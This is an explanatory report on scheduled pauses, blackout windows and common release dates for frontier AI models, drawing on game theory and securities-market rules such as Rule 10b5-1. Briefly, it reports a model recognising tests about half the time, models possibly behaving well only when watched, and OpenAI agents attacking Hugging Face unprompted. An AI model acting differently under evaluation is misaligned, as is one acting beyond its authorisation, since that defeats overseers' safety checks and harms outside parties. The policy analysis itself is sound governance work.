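# Scheduled Pauses and Blackout Windows for the Release of Dangerous AI Capabilities

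## What it means to schedule a pause in advance

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

In a scheduled pause, a developer, a group of developers or a government decides beforehand when a powerful AI model may be released, used inside the company or described in public. Most proposals concern frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their premise is that a company with a finished model, waiting customers and a rival close behind is badly placed to judge whether it should wait.

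### Where a pause can apply

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and a developer can stop one while continuing the others.

The earliest is pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic still released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller internal research runs also continued.

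Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, whether or not the public has access. Anthropic has delayed the "full" internal deployment of one frontier model, which would allow a smaller group of staff to keep using it. A ban on using a model for AI research is narrower still. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, and its reported wording does not bar the company from selling the model during those two weeks.

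A release can be limited to a chosen group or general, meaning open to any paying or public user. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and let more than 50 outside experts test it before offering it to the public in March 2023. A developer could also exclude outside testers and keep using the model internally. Cancelling a general release doesn't have to end work on the model either. When OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it said it hoped to use the same base model for further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

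Publishing findings is also separate from releasing a model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, while selling access to the model. In February 2019 it had done roughly the reverse with GPT-2, publishing a paper and a small version but holding back the full model until November.

Readers learn little from hearing that a company has "paused" unless they know which stage it paused, and the right stage depends on the feared harm. Delaying general release helps if the worry is that criminals will misuse a model. It does almost nothing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, because the company is already using the model internally. A halt to building stronger models would leave today's products available, as *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on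 its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains to listeners who picture someone unplugging ChatGPT.

### Dates, clocks and triggers

A pause also needs a start and an end, and there are three basic ways to set them.

The simplest way to schedule a pause is by date. Developers might agree, for example, to release new models only in June. Anyone could check whether a company had kept to this rule, but it would apply regardless of how dangerous a model was. A harmless model ready in July would wait eleven months, while a dangerous one ready in late May would wait only a few days. In September 2026, Zvi suggested a softer version in which Anthropic would release no new model at the level of its top lines until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another developer caught up.

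A clock runs for a fixed time from an event in the model's development, such as 90 days from the end of training. Every model then gets the same period of scrutiny, whenever it is ready. The difficulty is in defining the starting event, because developers go on adjusting a model long after pretraining. The rule must also define which models start the clock. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that Anthropic decides advance the frontier.

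A trigger starts the pause when a stated event or test result occurs, such as a model failing a safety test, and the pause lasts until the developer has met some condition. Of the three designs, only this one ties the length of the delay to the size of the danger, but it is also the hardest to write down. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a common limit to capability and not pass it until they can monitor their models better. One of his candidate measures is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). But each laboratory tests on different data, so the scores are not directly comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the score it got after pretraining. Pachocki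 therefore wants to use several measures together.

Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a model may recognise them. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a trigger that depends on bad behaviour in a test may never go off.

In practice, a pause can have both a date and a condition. Anthropic's pretraining delay runs until January, but the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The condition may well be sensible, but it makes the date less informative, because outsiders cannot tell what would satisfy Anthropic.

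### Two developers and a race

Game theory offers one reason to schedule a pause in advance. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model nearly ready and must choose between waiting for more safety work and rushing to release. Each developer scores the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
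| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing. Rushing gets A one more point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So two developers who are neither reckless nor misinformed can still both rush and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

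An agreement made in advance can change the payoffs if breaking it costs something. Suppose each developer loses an amount *p* when it rushes, such as a fine or a forfeited bond. Rushing then yields 4 − *p* against a rival who waits and 2 − *p* against a rival who rushes. Waiting is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. The penalty must apply to both developers, though. If only A faces it, A waits, B rushes, and A gets 1, the lowest payoff before penalties.

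Repetition can deter a developer from rushing, as a fine would. Suppose that the two developers face the same choice with each generation of models, and that each waits until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. Rushing first then gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. If a developer values a point in the next round at a fraction *d* of a point today, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is one half or more. A developer that cares enough about the future will therefore wait. But this works only if each can see what the other did, and only if no single round decides the contest. People who expect recursive self-improvement to give a lasting lead to the first developer to achieve it have reason to doubt the second condition.

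People in the AI industry describe their position in much the same terms as the game. The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI's policy also reflects the right-hand column of the table. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 the company wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

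The payoffs are an assumption, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes something like them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. If waiting alone were worth 2.5 instead of 1, the best reply to a rival who rushed would be to wait, though the best reply to a rival who waited would still be to rush. Amodei's account calls for some caution because he is describing his own company's strategy. Still, developers have sometimes waited alone. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence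 Control Question* (2026). How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on who is ahead. Zvi thought that Anthropic could hold back in the autumn because its latest model had a clear edge.

### When the promiser changes its mind

A promise can fail even without a rival. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But if people build there anyway, protecting their houses becomes the better policy. People foresee this and build despite the announcement.

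A developer that promises to delay a model may later prefer to release it. Suppose a developer promises in spring to hold its next model for 90 days. The promise immediately reassures legislators and attracts cautious staff. By autumn the developer has had most of those benefits and has paid for the training, so waiting now brings mainly disadvantages. If it decides afresh at that point, it will lean towards release, even if everyone was sincere in spring. Legislators who foresee this will give the promise little weight from the start.

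It is harder than the theory suggests to tell from outside whether a company changed a promise because it learned something or because the promise became inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, its policy no longer contained that promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main argument against fixing commitments in advance is that a strict rule also blocks good revisions.

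Kydland and Prescott proposed keeping rules simple, so that a breach is obvious, and making them slow to change. They suggested that new economic rules might take effect only two years after legislators passed them. Two years is a long time in AI, but a developer could follow the same principle by applying any change in its release rules only to models it has not yet begun to train.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain by giving up freedom of action. In his example, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A seller who has seen the bet knows that holding out for a higher price is pointless. An AI developer could bind itself similarly by signing a contract with a penalty or by giving an outside body a veto over release. A public statement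 binds the developer much more loosely, through its reputation.

A developer that schedules a pause may talk itself out of waiting, even if it has no rivals, or it may wait and lose ground to a rival that rushes. These two failures have different remedies. A penalty contract signed by one company can help keep that company to its plan, but it doesn't bind competitors. A promise to wait only if everyone else waits protects the company from being overtaken, but it may never take effect. Tech Trenches called an earlier Anthropic pledge of this type "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." A law that covers every developer could address both failures if it is enforced.

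### From the 2023 letter to the replies of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the first widely known proposal for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading developer announced such a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly rejected the idea because he said it missed technical nuance, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

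Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. He compares studying that year's models for the risks of later ones to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The letter's signatories wanted to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Amodei objects that the models were too weak to show what such protocols should contain.

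By the summer of 2026, AI companies themselves were calling for ways to slow development. In June, days after Anthropic had called for the option to pause, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* puts the later total above 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. In terms of the game, they wanted the means to make an agreement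 hold before anyone had to decide whether to make one.

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

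The replies came quickly. Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other laboratories (Ghaffary and Metz, *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, 11 September). He now agreed to match the commitment on evaluators and said companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 14 September he added that "pace" did not mean "stop" (Exame, *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

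In his second essay, in November, Amodei set out principles for legislation and repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks him to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and suspects he would not.

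## The rules of the securities markets that could be borrowed

Securities regulators have long dealt with people who learn important facts before the public does and can choose when to act on them. A common remedy is to set the timing of trades in advance, so that an executive doesn't decide whether to sell her shares on the day she learns that revenue has collapsed. Because share trades leave dated records, researchers can measure how often insiders get around such rules. There have been too few AI pauses to provide comparable evidence, so the securities markets are a good place to look for designs that fail.

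A trading blackout restricts people who hold inside information, so a company loses almost nothing when its finance director has to wait a month to sell shares. A release blackout holds back the product itself, which means the developer gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Companies' willingness to adopt trading blackouts is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would accept release blackouts.

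### Trading blackouts around earnings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges report their results every quarter. Senior staff know roughly what each report will contain weeks before outside investors do. The figures are often material non-public information, meaning unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. US law forbids insiders to trade on such information.

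Most companies set a blackout window instead of leaving each executive to judge what information is material. During this fixed period, nobody on a list of insiders may trade, whether or not they know anything useful. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, explain that companies prefer such bright-line rules because they are easier to administer and monitor. They cite a survey from 2000 in which more than 90 percent of public companies had a formal insider trading policy.

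No US statute requires a blackout before earnings, so each company decides whom its blackout covers and how long it lasts. A typical blackout starts a couple of weeks before the quarter ends and lifts a day or two after the company publishes its results. Even outside the blackout, many companies require insiders to get the legal department's approval before each trade (preclearance). The company can waive its own policy, and an employee who breaks it may lose a bonus or a job. An employee who also traded on inside information faces civil fines of up to three times the profit made or loss avoided and, in criminal cases, up to 20 years in prison.

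A company's internal policy can help create a legal duty. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, for allegedly buying shares in a similar company, Incyte, after learning that Medivation was about to be acquired. According to Honigsberg and Jackson, the SEC relied partly on Medivation's policy barring staff from using confidential information in their personal trading, and the court also relied on it when it let the case proceed. A published AI release policy might gain legal weight in a similar way, but only if an existing law allowed legal action over a breach.

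In the European Union, the ban is set by law. *Prohibition of dealing*, guidance from the German regulator BaFin, explains that senior managers may not trade their company's shares or debt during a closed period of 30 calendar days before the company announces an interim or year-end report. Practical Law gives the same length and scope for the United Kingdom. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, confirmed in *Timing of the closed period* (2016) that each report has one closed period.

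This ban applies to managers. It doesn't cover a company's transactions in its own shares, even when those same managers make the decision, according to ESMA's *Application of the prohibition contained in Article 19(11) MAR to issuers* (2018). Some companies extend the ban to more people than the law does. For example, the Finnish software company Qt also applies it to staff who work on financial reporting, according to its *Closed Window*.

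A company may let a manager trade during the closed period, but only on grounds set out in law, such as severe financial difficulty that forces an immediate sale of shares. The EU revised the rules on this permission in 2026, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*. EU countries must allow their regulators to fine an individual at least €500,000 for a serious breach. An AI developer that can lift its own pause for any reason is much less restrained than a company that may give permission only on listed grounds.

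### Trading plans fixed in advance

Senior executives have material nonpublic information so often that they could rarely sell shares without legal risk. The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 partly to solve this problem. An executive who has no such information can write a plan for future trades, which can then go ahead even if she learns something material later. The plan must fix the amount, price and date of each trade, give a formula for them, or leave the decisions to somebody who does not have the information. If the SEC accuses her of insider trading, she can use the plan as a defence, but she must prove that she met the conditions.

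This resembles a scheduled AI pause, because the executive decides before she is tempted. But the original rule had two serious gaps. It set no minimum wait, so an executive could adopt a plan and sell on the same day, and it let her cancel the plan. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) describes insiders who could set up several plans with different prices, wait for inside information, and then cancel the plans that this information showed to be less profitable.

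Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, give the example of a pharmaceutical executive who schedules a sale of her shares for shortly before the company announces the results of a drug trial. If she learns that the drug has failed, she lets the sale go ahead at the old price. If she learns that it works, she cancels and sells later for more. She didn't know the results when she made the plan, but it gave her an option that other shareholders lacked.

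Researchers disagreed about how common this was. Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009) found that insiders' sales under plans systematically came after good company performance and before bad. It also found evidence that insiders ended plans early before price rises. Sen, who examined sales reported between January 2003 and June 2006, found that returns after plan sales were statistically indistinguishable from zero and argued that the usual way of averaging returns had biased earlier results. The question was hard to settle because companies did not have to disclose the plans.

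Larcker and colleagues had better data, covering 20,595 trading plans adopted by 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies and $105.3 billion of stock sales between January 2016 and May 2020. When the first sale came within 30 days of a plan's adoption, the shares did 2.5 percent worse than those of industry peers over the next six months. They did 1.5 percent worse when the wait was 30 to 60 days, and the effect disappeared when it was longer than 60 days.

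About half of the plans consisted of a single trade, and these avoided losses however long the executive waited. Another warning sign was a first sale before the company announced earnings for the quarter in which the executive had adopted the plan. About 38 percent of plans had such a sale, and the shares then lagged behind their peers by 2 to 3 percent. The pattern doesn't prove that any particular executive broke the law, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would be surprising if luck explained all of it.

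### The 2022 reform and a worked example

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022. eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* gives the current text, which introduced a cooling-off period, the time that must pass between adopting a plan and the first trade under it. For directors and officers it lasts until the later of two dates:

- 90 days after adoption
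- two business days after the company files its financial results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan

It never lasts more than 120 days. Other employees wait 30 days, and the company itself doesn't have to wait at all.

The amendments also require insiders to act in good faith throughout the life of a plan, where previously they had to do so only when setting it up. Directors and officers must certify that they have no material nonpublic information when they adopt a plan. With limited exceptions, an insider may have only one plan running at a time and may adopt only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade counts as ending the plan and adopting a new one, so the waiting period starts again.

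Suppose a US company whose financial year follows the calendar year publishes its annual results on 28 January 2026. On Monday 2 February, while the trading window is open, its chief financial officer adopts a plan to sell 5,000 shares on the second Tuesday of each month at a price of at least $50.

Ninety days from adoption is 3 May. The company announces its first-quarter earnings on 28 April, but this does not start the two-day count. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC changes requirements for Rule 10b5-1 plans*, a press release furnished on Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, does not qualify as disclosure of results. The count starts when the company files its full quarterly report on Thursday 7 May, and two business days later is Monday 11 May. That is after 3 May and well before the 120-day maximum of 2 June, so she can first sell on Tuesday 12 May.

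On 20 May she learns that the company is about to lose its largest customer. The sale planned for 9 June can still go ahead, because she scheduled it before she knew. She can't double it to 10,000 shares, though, because that would create a new plan, and she could not honestly certify that she knows nothing material.

If the secret were good news, she might want to cancel the June sale instead. The rule does not directly forbid that, but a cancellation could count against her when she has to show good faith, and the company would have to disclose it in its next quarterly report.

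The 90- and 120-day waiting periods are based on the reporting calendar. A quarter lasts about 90 days, and companies on average publish their results within 30 days of its end. The SEC originally proposed 120 days for every director and officer, so that whatever an insider knew about the quarter would normally be public before she could trade. It explained that outsiders find it difficult to determine whether an insider knew something material when she adopted a trading plan. With a fixed waiting period, anyone with the records can check whether she waited long enough. An AI waiting period could similarly be based on how long a particular task takes, such as outside testing.

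### What the reform changed

Insiders complied with the new waiting period. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of a plan's adoption fell from 31.1 percent to 1.7 percent. Plan sales also became less likely to come just before a disappointing earnings report. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title (2025) adds that trades now cluster just beyond the 90-day cutoff.

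It is less clear whether insiders now profit less overall. Divakaruni, Tveiten and Hvide, in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, studied 158,000 share sales by executives and found that abnormal returns did not decline after the reform. They suggest that some insiders had already been policing themselves, and that others shifted their opportunistic trades to just within what the new rule allows. Kim and colleagues report that insiders who had previously sold soon after adopting plans continued to trade opportunistically outside them, which partly fits this explanation. But they also found that sales outside plans became less opportunistic on average, which conflicts with the first study.

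Cancellation of trading plans still seems to be a weakness. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after insiders ended their plans, which suggests that some insiders foresaw good news. Companies disclose these cancellations only in quarterly reports, and the researchers suspect that faster disclosure would be a better deterrent.

Even where behaviour did improve, the waiting period may not have been the only cause. Honigsberg and Jackson point out that companies had reasons to tighten their internal policies throughout the period from 2020 to 2023. Law firms were urging them to do so, and the authorities were bringing new kinds of case, such as the prosecution of an executive named Peizer for allegedly adopting plans when he already had inside information. An AI developer could easily adopt a 90-day waiting period, but would find it harder to reproduce the legal departments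 and fear of prosecution that may have made it work.

The reform may also have had a downside. Insider sales convey information to the market, and Kim and colleagues found that share prices became somewhat less efficient at the companies most affected. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025) argues that tighter rules don't necessarily have this effect. It reports that people looked up the affected companies' filings more often after the reform, which suggests that outside investors began doing more of their own research.

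### Quiet periods and lock-ups

US law restricts what a company may say when it offers shares to the public. The restrictions apply during a "quiet period" and bind the company, its executives and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. The quiet period starts when the company begins preparing the offering and, for a company newly listed on an exchange, commonly ends 25 days after the offering begins. Before filing a registration statement with the SEC, the company generally may not offer the shares. After filing, it must make most written offers through a prospectus, a legal document that describes the business and its risks.

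The SEC's rules include exceptions that allow a company, for example, to keep publishing ordinary factual news about its business and to sound out large institutional investors. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to return their shares and get their money back. Google faced this problem in August 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before the company's shares were due to start trading. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy shares back.

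In a lock-up, founders, staff and early investors promise the underwriters not to sell their shares for a set time after the company goes public, typically 180 days. This restriction is contractual, and US securities law does not generally require it. It ends on the agreed date unless the lead underwriter releases someone sooner. If that person is a director or officer, industry rules require a public announcement at least two business days before the release. A holder who tries to sell early can be sued for breach of contract, and the company's share registrar will often refuse to process the transfer.

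The underwriter has a commercial reason to enforce the promise because it has just sold shares to its own clients, who would lose money if insiders sold many shares at once. An AI developer that bound itself by contract would also need a counterparty that would be harmed by an early release. An insurer that covers the developer's liability might be one. A charity with no money at stake might enforce the contract less strictly, though it might also care more about safety.

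### Market-wide trading halts

US exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. These halts, called circuit breakers, apply to everyone who trades on the exchanges. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. After a 15-minute halt, the exchanges reopen with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

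Companies and brokers cannot waive a trading halt, and they can hardly break one, because the exchange does not carry out the trades. Few other restraints in the securities markets are enforced so directly. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a computing provider that could cut off a developer's training run.

Investors who see a trading halt coming can make it more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of investors trading over time to compare a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. As MIT Sloan explains, in the market with a circuit breaker, prices swung more sharply as they neared the limit that triggers a halt, trading activity jumped, and the halt became more likely. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Investors who fear being stuck with shares during a halt have a reason to sell before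 it begins, which pushes the market closer to the halt. The researchers also examined market data, which they say support the model's predictions.

China offers the best-known example. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the following day, after it had been in force for four trading days.

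*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that rose to their individual daily limits while the rest of the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull towards those limits grew six-fold when the index came within 3 percent of triggering a market-wide halt. Because these shares were rising, this is weak evidence of how halts affect selling. Prices were also already falling before the rule took effect, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the halts caused.

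AI developers might react similarly to a shared limit on capability of the kind Pachocki has proposed. A developer that expected a halt could hurry to finish a large training run before the limit took effect. The effect could be weaker than in securities markets, because a few large developers may find it easier to coordinate than thousands of anonymous traders. It could also be stronger, because a finished model stays useful throughout the pause.

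### Matching the devices to AI rules

In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly (2025) argue for applying the disclosure rules of securities law to AI. They want the SEC to define which AI incidents are material, including systemic model failures and significant changes to safety guardrails. Companies would report such incidents promptly on Form 8-K and discuss their management of AI risks every year. They also want large private AI companies to follow the disclosure rules that apply to listed ones. Their article does not propose release windows or waiting periods. The pairings in the table below are original to this comparison.

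| Securities device | Possible AI rule | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trading blackout | Only a named safety team may use a new model until the developer publishes its test results | Publishing results ends insiders' advantage over investors. It does not make a dangerous model safe. |
| 10b5-1 plan | The developer files a release plan in advance, and bringing the date forward restarts a 90-day clock | Insiders abuse trading plans by cancelling sales. A developer that cancels a release is usually being cautious. |
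| Quiet period | The developer may not promote a model before publishing a full safety report | Silence about a dangerous model may deprive the public of a warning. |
| Lock-up | The developer signs a contract not to release a finished model for 180 days | An underwriter has clients to protect. The other party to an AI contract may lose nothing by waiving it. |
| Trading halt | All developers stop training when a shared measure of capability crosses a limit | Everybody can see a share index, but developers test their own models. Safety work may take months, not minutes. |

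The second row affects how an AI rule should treat changes of plan. Under Rule 10b5-1, changing a planned trade in either direction restarts the waiting period, because an insider can profit from selling more or from selling less. An AI rule could instead let a developer postpone or cancel a release at any time, and restart the waiting period only when the developer brings the release forward or makes the model more capable.

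Strauss and O'Reilly's approach has a different limit, because it ties disclosure to AI's effects on a company's operations, customers and earnings, which are what investors care about. A release that endangers people who are neither customers nor shareholders could raise earnings, at least for a while. Investors would want to know about the legal risk, but their interests would not cover all of the harm. AI companies' staff could also trade on what they know about coming releases, and ordinary securities law may apply directly to such trades.

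Dated records may be the part of the securities system that AI developers most easily overlook. Executives had to report some planned sales on Form 144, but the SEC accepted the form on paper. Larcker and colleagues report that 99 percent of the forms from 2016 to 2019 arrived by mail, and that the SEC kept them in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days. The researchers could study the plans only because a commercial firm had been scanning the forms. Even with a legal duty to report, a regulator and heavy penalties, outsiders could barely see how insiders were using the rule. A developer that pauses voluntarily typically has no duty to file anything.

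## Shared release dates and minimum gaps between releases

The public can see when a developer releases a model, even if the developer files nothing with a regulator. Some proposals use this fact to set one release date for all developers. Others would have each developer leave a minimum gap between releases.

### One calendar for every developer

A plan known as rolling thresholds, which its author set out in an online essay, works through a common date in detail. A regulator would cap the size of training runs, measured for example in computing operations or in parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). It would raise the cap once a year:

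1. Each company that wants to train a model at the new size first registers a plan. The plan describes how the company expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the training run.
2. On 1 January the regulator raises the cap, and training can start.
3. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived at the same moment. It takes later ones in order of arrival.
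4. The regulator tests the models until December, partly with tests that it keeps secret. Outsiders, including rival companies, get limited access so that they can try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour.
5. On 31 December the regulator approves for sale the models that behaved as expected and showed no sign of deception or other danger.
6. Safety researchers study the approved models during the following year and build tests for the next size. If no model passes, the next rise in the cap has to wait.

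Models two or three generations behind the cap would need no approval at all.

Suppose developer A submits its model on 31 January, developer B submits on 29 June, and both may start selling on 31 December. A gains no sales by finishing five months sooner, and would have done better to spend those months testing or improving the model. But a developer that misses the deadline and submits on 2 July joins a queue behind the others and might reach customers later, so one that expects to finish in early July has a strong reason to cut corners in June.

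Approval covers only sale, so unless a separate rule forbade it, A could use its model in its own research from February to December.

The regulator has power over developers because it controls access to the US market. According to the plan, a frontier training run costs too much for a company to train a model it couldn't sell there. The plan compares AI developers to drug companies, which abandon medicines that the US regulator would reject, even if another country would accept them.

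### A similar idea for stock exchanges

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, had already proposed a similar rule for share trading. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose somebody is offering a share at $10.00 when news makes it worth $10.05. The trader whose order arrives first gains five cents, and one who is a microsecond slower gains nothing.

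Trading firms therefore spend heavily on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and his co-authors studied price gaps between a futures contract traded in Chicago and a matching fund traded in New York. As traders got faster, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

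They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price. Traders who all saw the same news would have to outbid one another. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than a rival would benefit only if the news came in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand.

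*Rolling thresholds* treats models the way a batch auction treats orders. The main logic carries over, since a small lead earns nothing if everyone in the batch counts as simultaneous, but some assumptions behind batch auctions fit AI badly. Developers know all year that the deadline is 30 June, so they can aim for it. Traders can't aim for the end of an interval because news reaches them at unpredictable moments. Customers may also lose a good deal by waiting six months for a better model, while investors lose almost nothing by waiting a tenth of a second. Finally, a developer can use a model before releasing it, but an order is worthless until the exchange carries it out.

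Common release dates differ from batch auctions most in what replaces competition on speed. Traders in a batch auction compete on price, which is what an exchange wants, while AI developers with a common release date would compete to have the best model on that day.

### How a common date changes the game

In the two-developer game described earlier, rushing was the better choice whatever the rival did, because the first to release took customers from the second. Suppose a regulator holds both models until the same date. Rushing no longer gets a model to market sooner, but it still means less safety work. This makes the model more likely to fail the regulator's tests, which lowers the developer's payoff by a small amount *c*.

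| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 3 − *c* |
| A rushes | A gets 3 − *c*, B gets 3 | A gets 3 − *c*, B gets 3 − *c* |

Each developer now does better by waiting, whatever the other does. This holds without trust between them, but only if neither can sell early. If A can sell before the shared date and keep the customers it wins, the payoffs return to their original values.

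The table also assumes that developers can't gain by making their models more capable. Suppose each developer has the same six months to divide between safety and capability. If A spends all six on capability and B doesn't, A has the better model on release day and might get 4 to B's 1. If both do, they get 2 each. This is the original dilemma, with capability work in place of rushing. The regulator's tests are the main protection against it, because a model that fails can't be sold. A common date with weak tests could give developers more time to build something dangerous.

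*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats release timing as a continuous choice made by each of two firms. Each firm's model improves over time, but at a slowing rate. A firm's payoff is the value of its model at release, discounted for the delay and multiplied by the firm's market share. The first firm to release gets a share α, which is more than half, and the second gets 1 − α. If they release together, they split the market equally.

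In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets a 70 percent share (α), and a firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units. If two firms both planned to release then, either could raise its share from 50 to 70 percent by releasing slightly earlier. Each would keep moving ahead of the other until about 0.38, where coming first is worth no more than coming second with a better model. Under the formula, each firm earns about 0.21 in this race, but would earn about 0.36 with a binding joint date of 2.40. Qi adds that firms will ignore a joint date unless others can see a breach and punish it.

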